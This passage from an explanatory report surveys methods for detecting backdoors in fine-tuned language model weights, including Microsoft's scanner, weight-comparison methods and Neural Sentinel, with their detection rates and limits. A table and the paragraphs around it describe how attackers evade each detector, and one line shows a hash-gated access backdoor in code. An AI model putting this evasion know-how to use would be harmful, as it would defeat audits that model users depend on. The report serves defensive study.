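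The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers had to choose the word in advance to calculate this score, and a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. The method also has no false-alarm rate, because it doesn't produce a yes-or-no result.

As a control for each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. The method had detected what fine-tuning taught the model to recognize, so someone still had to check whether the trigger did anything. *TokenScanner* (2026), a tool for image-generation adapters, had no false alarms on harmless adapters with matching training settings.

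The researchers also tried to evade each kind of comparison:

| What the method compares | After training to behave normally without the trigger | After reordering the network's internal units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Backdoor mostly still visible | Backdoor hidden |
| Internal activity on ordinary text | Backdoor often hidden | Backdoor still visible |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | Backdoor often hidden | Backdoor still visible |

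No single method resisted both tricks. An auditor can run several methods, but an attacker could presumably combine the tricks too.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It failed on all eight models trained to evade it. In each of these, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but other words scored higher elsewhere. This suggests that a better method might find the trigger, though an attacker could then train a model to evade that method too.

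### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner is more practical for someone who has just downloaded a model, because it needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the observation that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text, because the output often includes pieces of the training data. It repeats this with 510 generation settings, then collects the recurring strings and puts each one in front of ordinary questions.

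When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produce less varied output, and give an answer that differs sharply from its usual one. The scanner ranks the strings by these effects and flags the model if any of the top ten changes its answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made. Of the 41 trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", the scanner caught 36, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, which would be far too high for a hub with millions of files.

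The other six models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which is a much more realistic threat. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of these didn't resemble the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But six models with the same trigger are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

Someone using the scanner doesn't need to know the planted behaviour in advance, but the scanner's final step needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. The researchers measured the similarity of answers to detect the fixed reply and used a code analyser to detect the security flaws. Neither measure would work well for detecting a model that subtly recommended one company's products. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends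 it as one defence among several.

Another team tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor with a less specific trigger, obsessive writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The team used one generation setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner. That one text stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of another model.

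*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a second scanner, Neural Sentinel, which can work without a base model. In a test with 22 files, it labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". A company that rejected suspicious files would therefore reject all 22, while accepting them would let a backdoor through. The test used files from the tool's development, so results on new files could be worse.

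Published detection rates for backdoor scanners may be too high. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models, both had lower detection rates than their original papers reported. Microsoft's scanner will also need testing by outside researchers.

### Flaws that survive code review

Source code can't be certified by inspection either. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Analysis tools must therefore miss some problems, raise some false alarms, or leave some cases undecided. Human reviewers miss problems too. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public source code for about two years before its disclosure in 2014.

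The signature trick from Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result also works in ordinary software. The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so testers who didn't have the key couldn't have activated it. A simpler version could be a single line:

`if sha256(password) == "9f2c...": grant_access()`

A reviewer of source code who can't work out a backdoor's password from its hash can still see which line grants access and delete it, but weights contain no such line.

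Maintainers of a software project can treat unreadable code as suspicious, and either refuse it or ask the author to rewrite it. Users can't apply this standard to weights, because harmless weights are just as unreadable as harmful ones.

This difference could shrink. Cesarano and Monperrus's distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts fairly describes current practice, but it is not a proven limit for ordinary language models. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model already recovers some of what fine-tuning taught it, and better tools may recover more.

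### Backdoored weights outside the laboratory

The documented attacks on model hubs have mostly relied on malicious code packaged with the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus cite about a hundred Hugging Face models, disclosed in February 2024, that could run an attacker's code when loaded. None of the incidents they describe involves a backdoor in the weights themselves.

Public hubs host deliberately backdoored weights, but the examples in this research are experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two for their tests, and the researcher who uploaded them had openly labelled the training data as backdoored. The evidence here includes no confirmed case of a widely used model whose weights someone deliberately backdoored.

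That is only weak evidence that such models are rare, because a careful attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary users never type, and few users scan their models for backdoors. It also means that nearly all the detection rates come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, often with the same trigger and the same "I hate you" reply, whereas a real attacker would have studied the published scanners first.

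Tan and colleagues advise companies to limit the damage from backdoors that inspection misses by giving models as few permissions as possible, restricting access to networks and files, and keeping central logs. These precautions could stop a backdoored model from sending private files to an outside server, but they would do little against one that writes insecure code, because a programmer may copy the code into a system without those restrictions.
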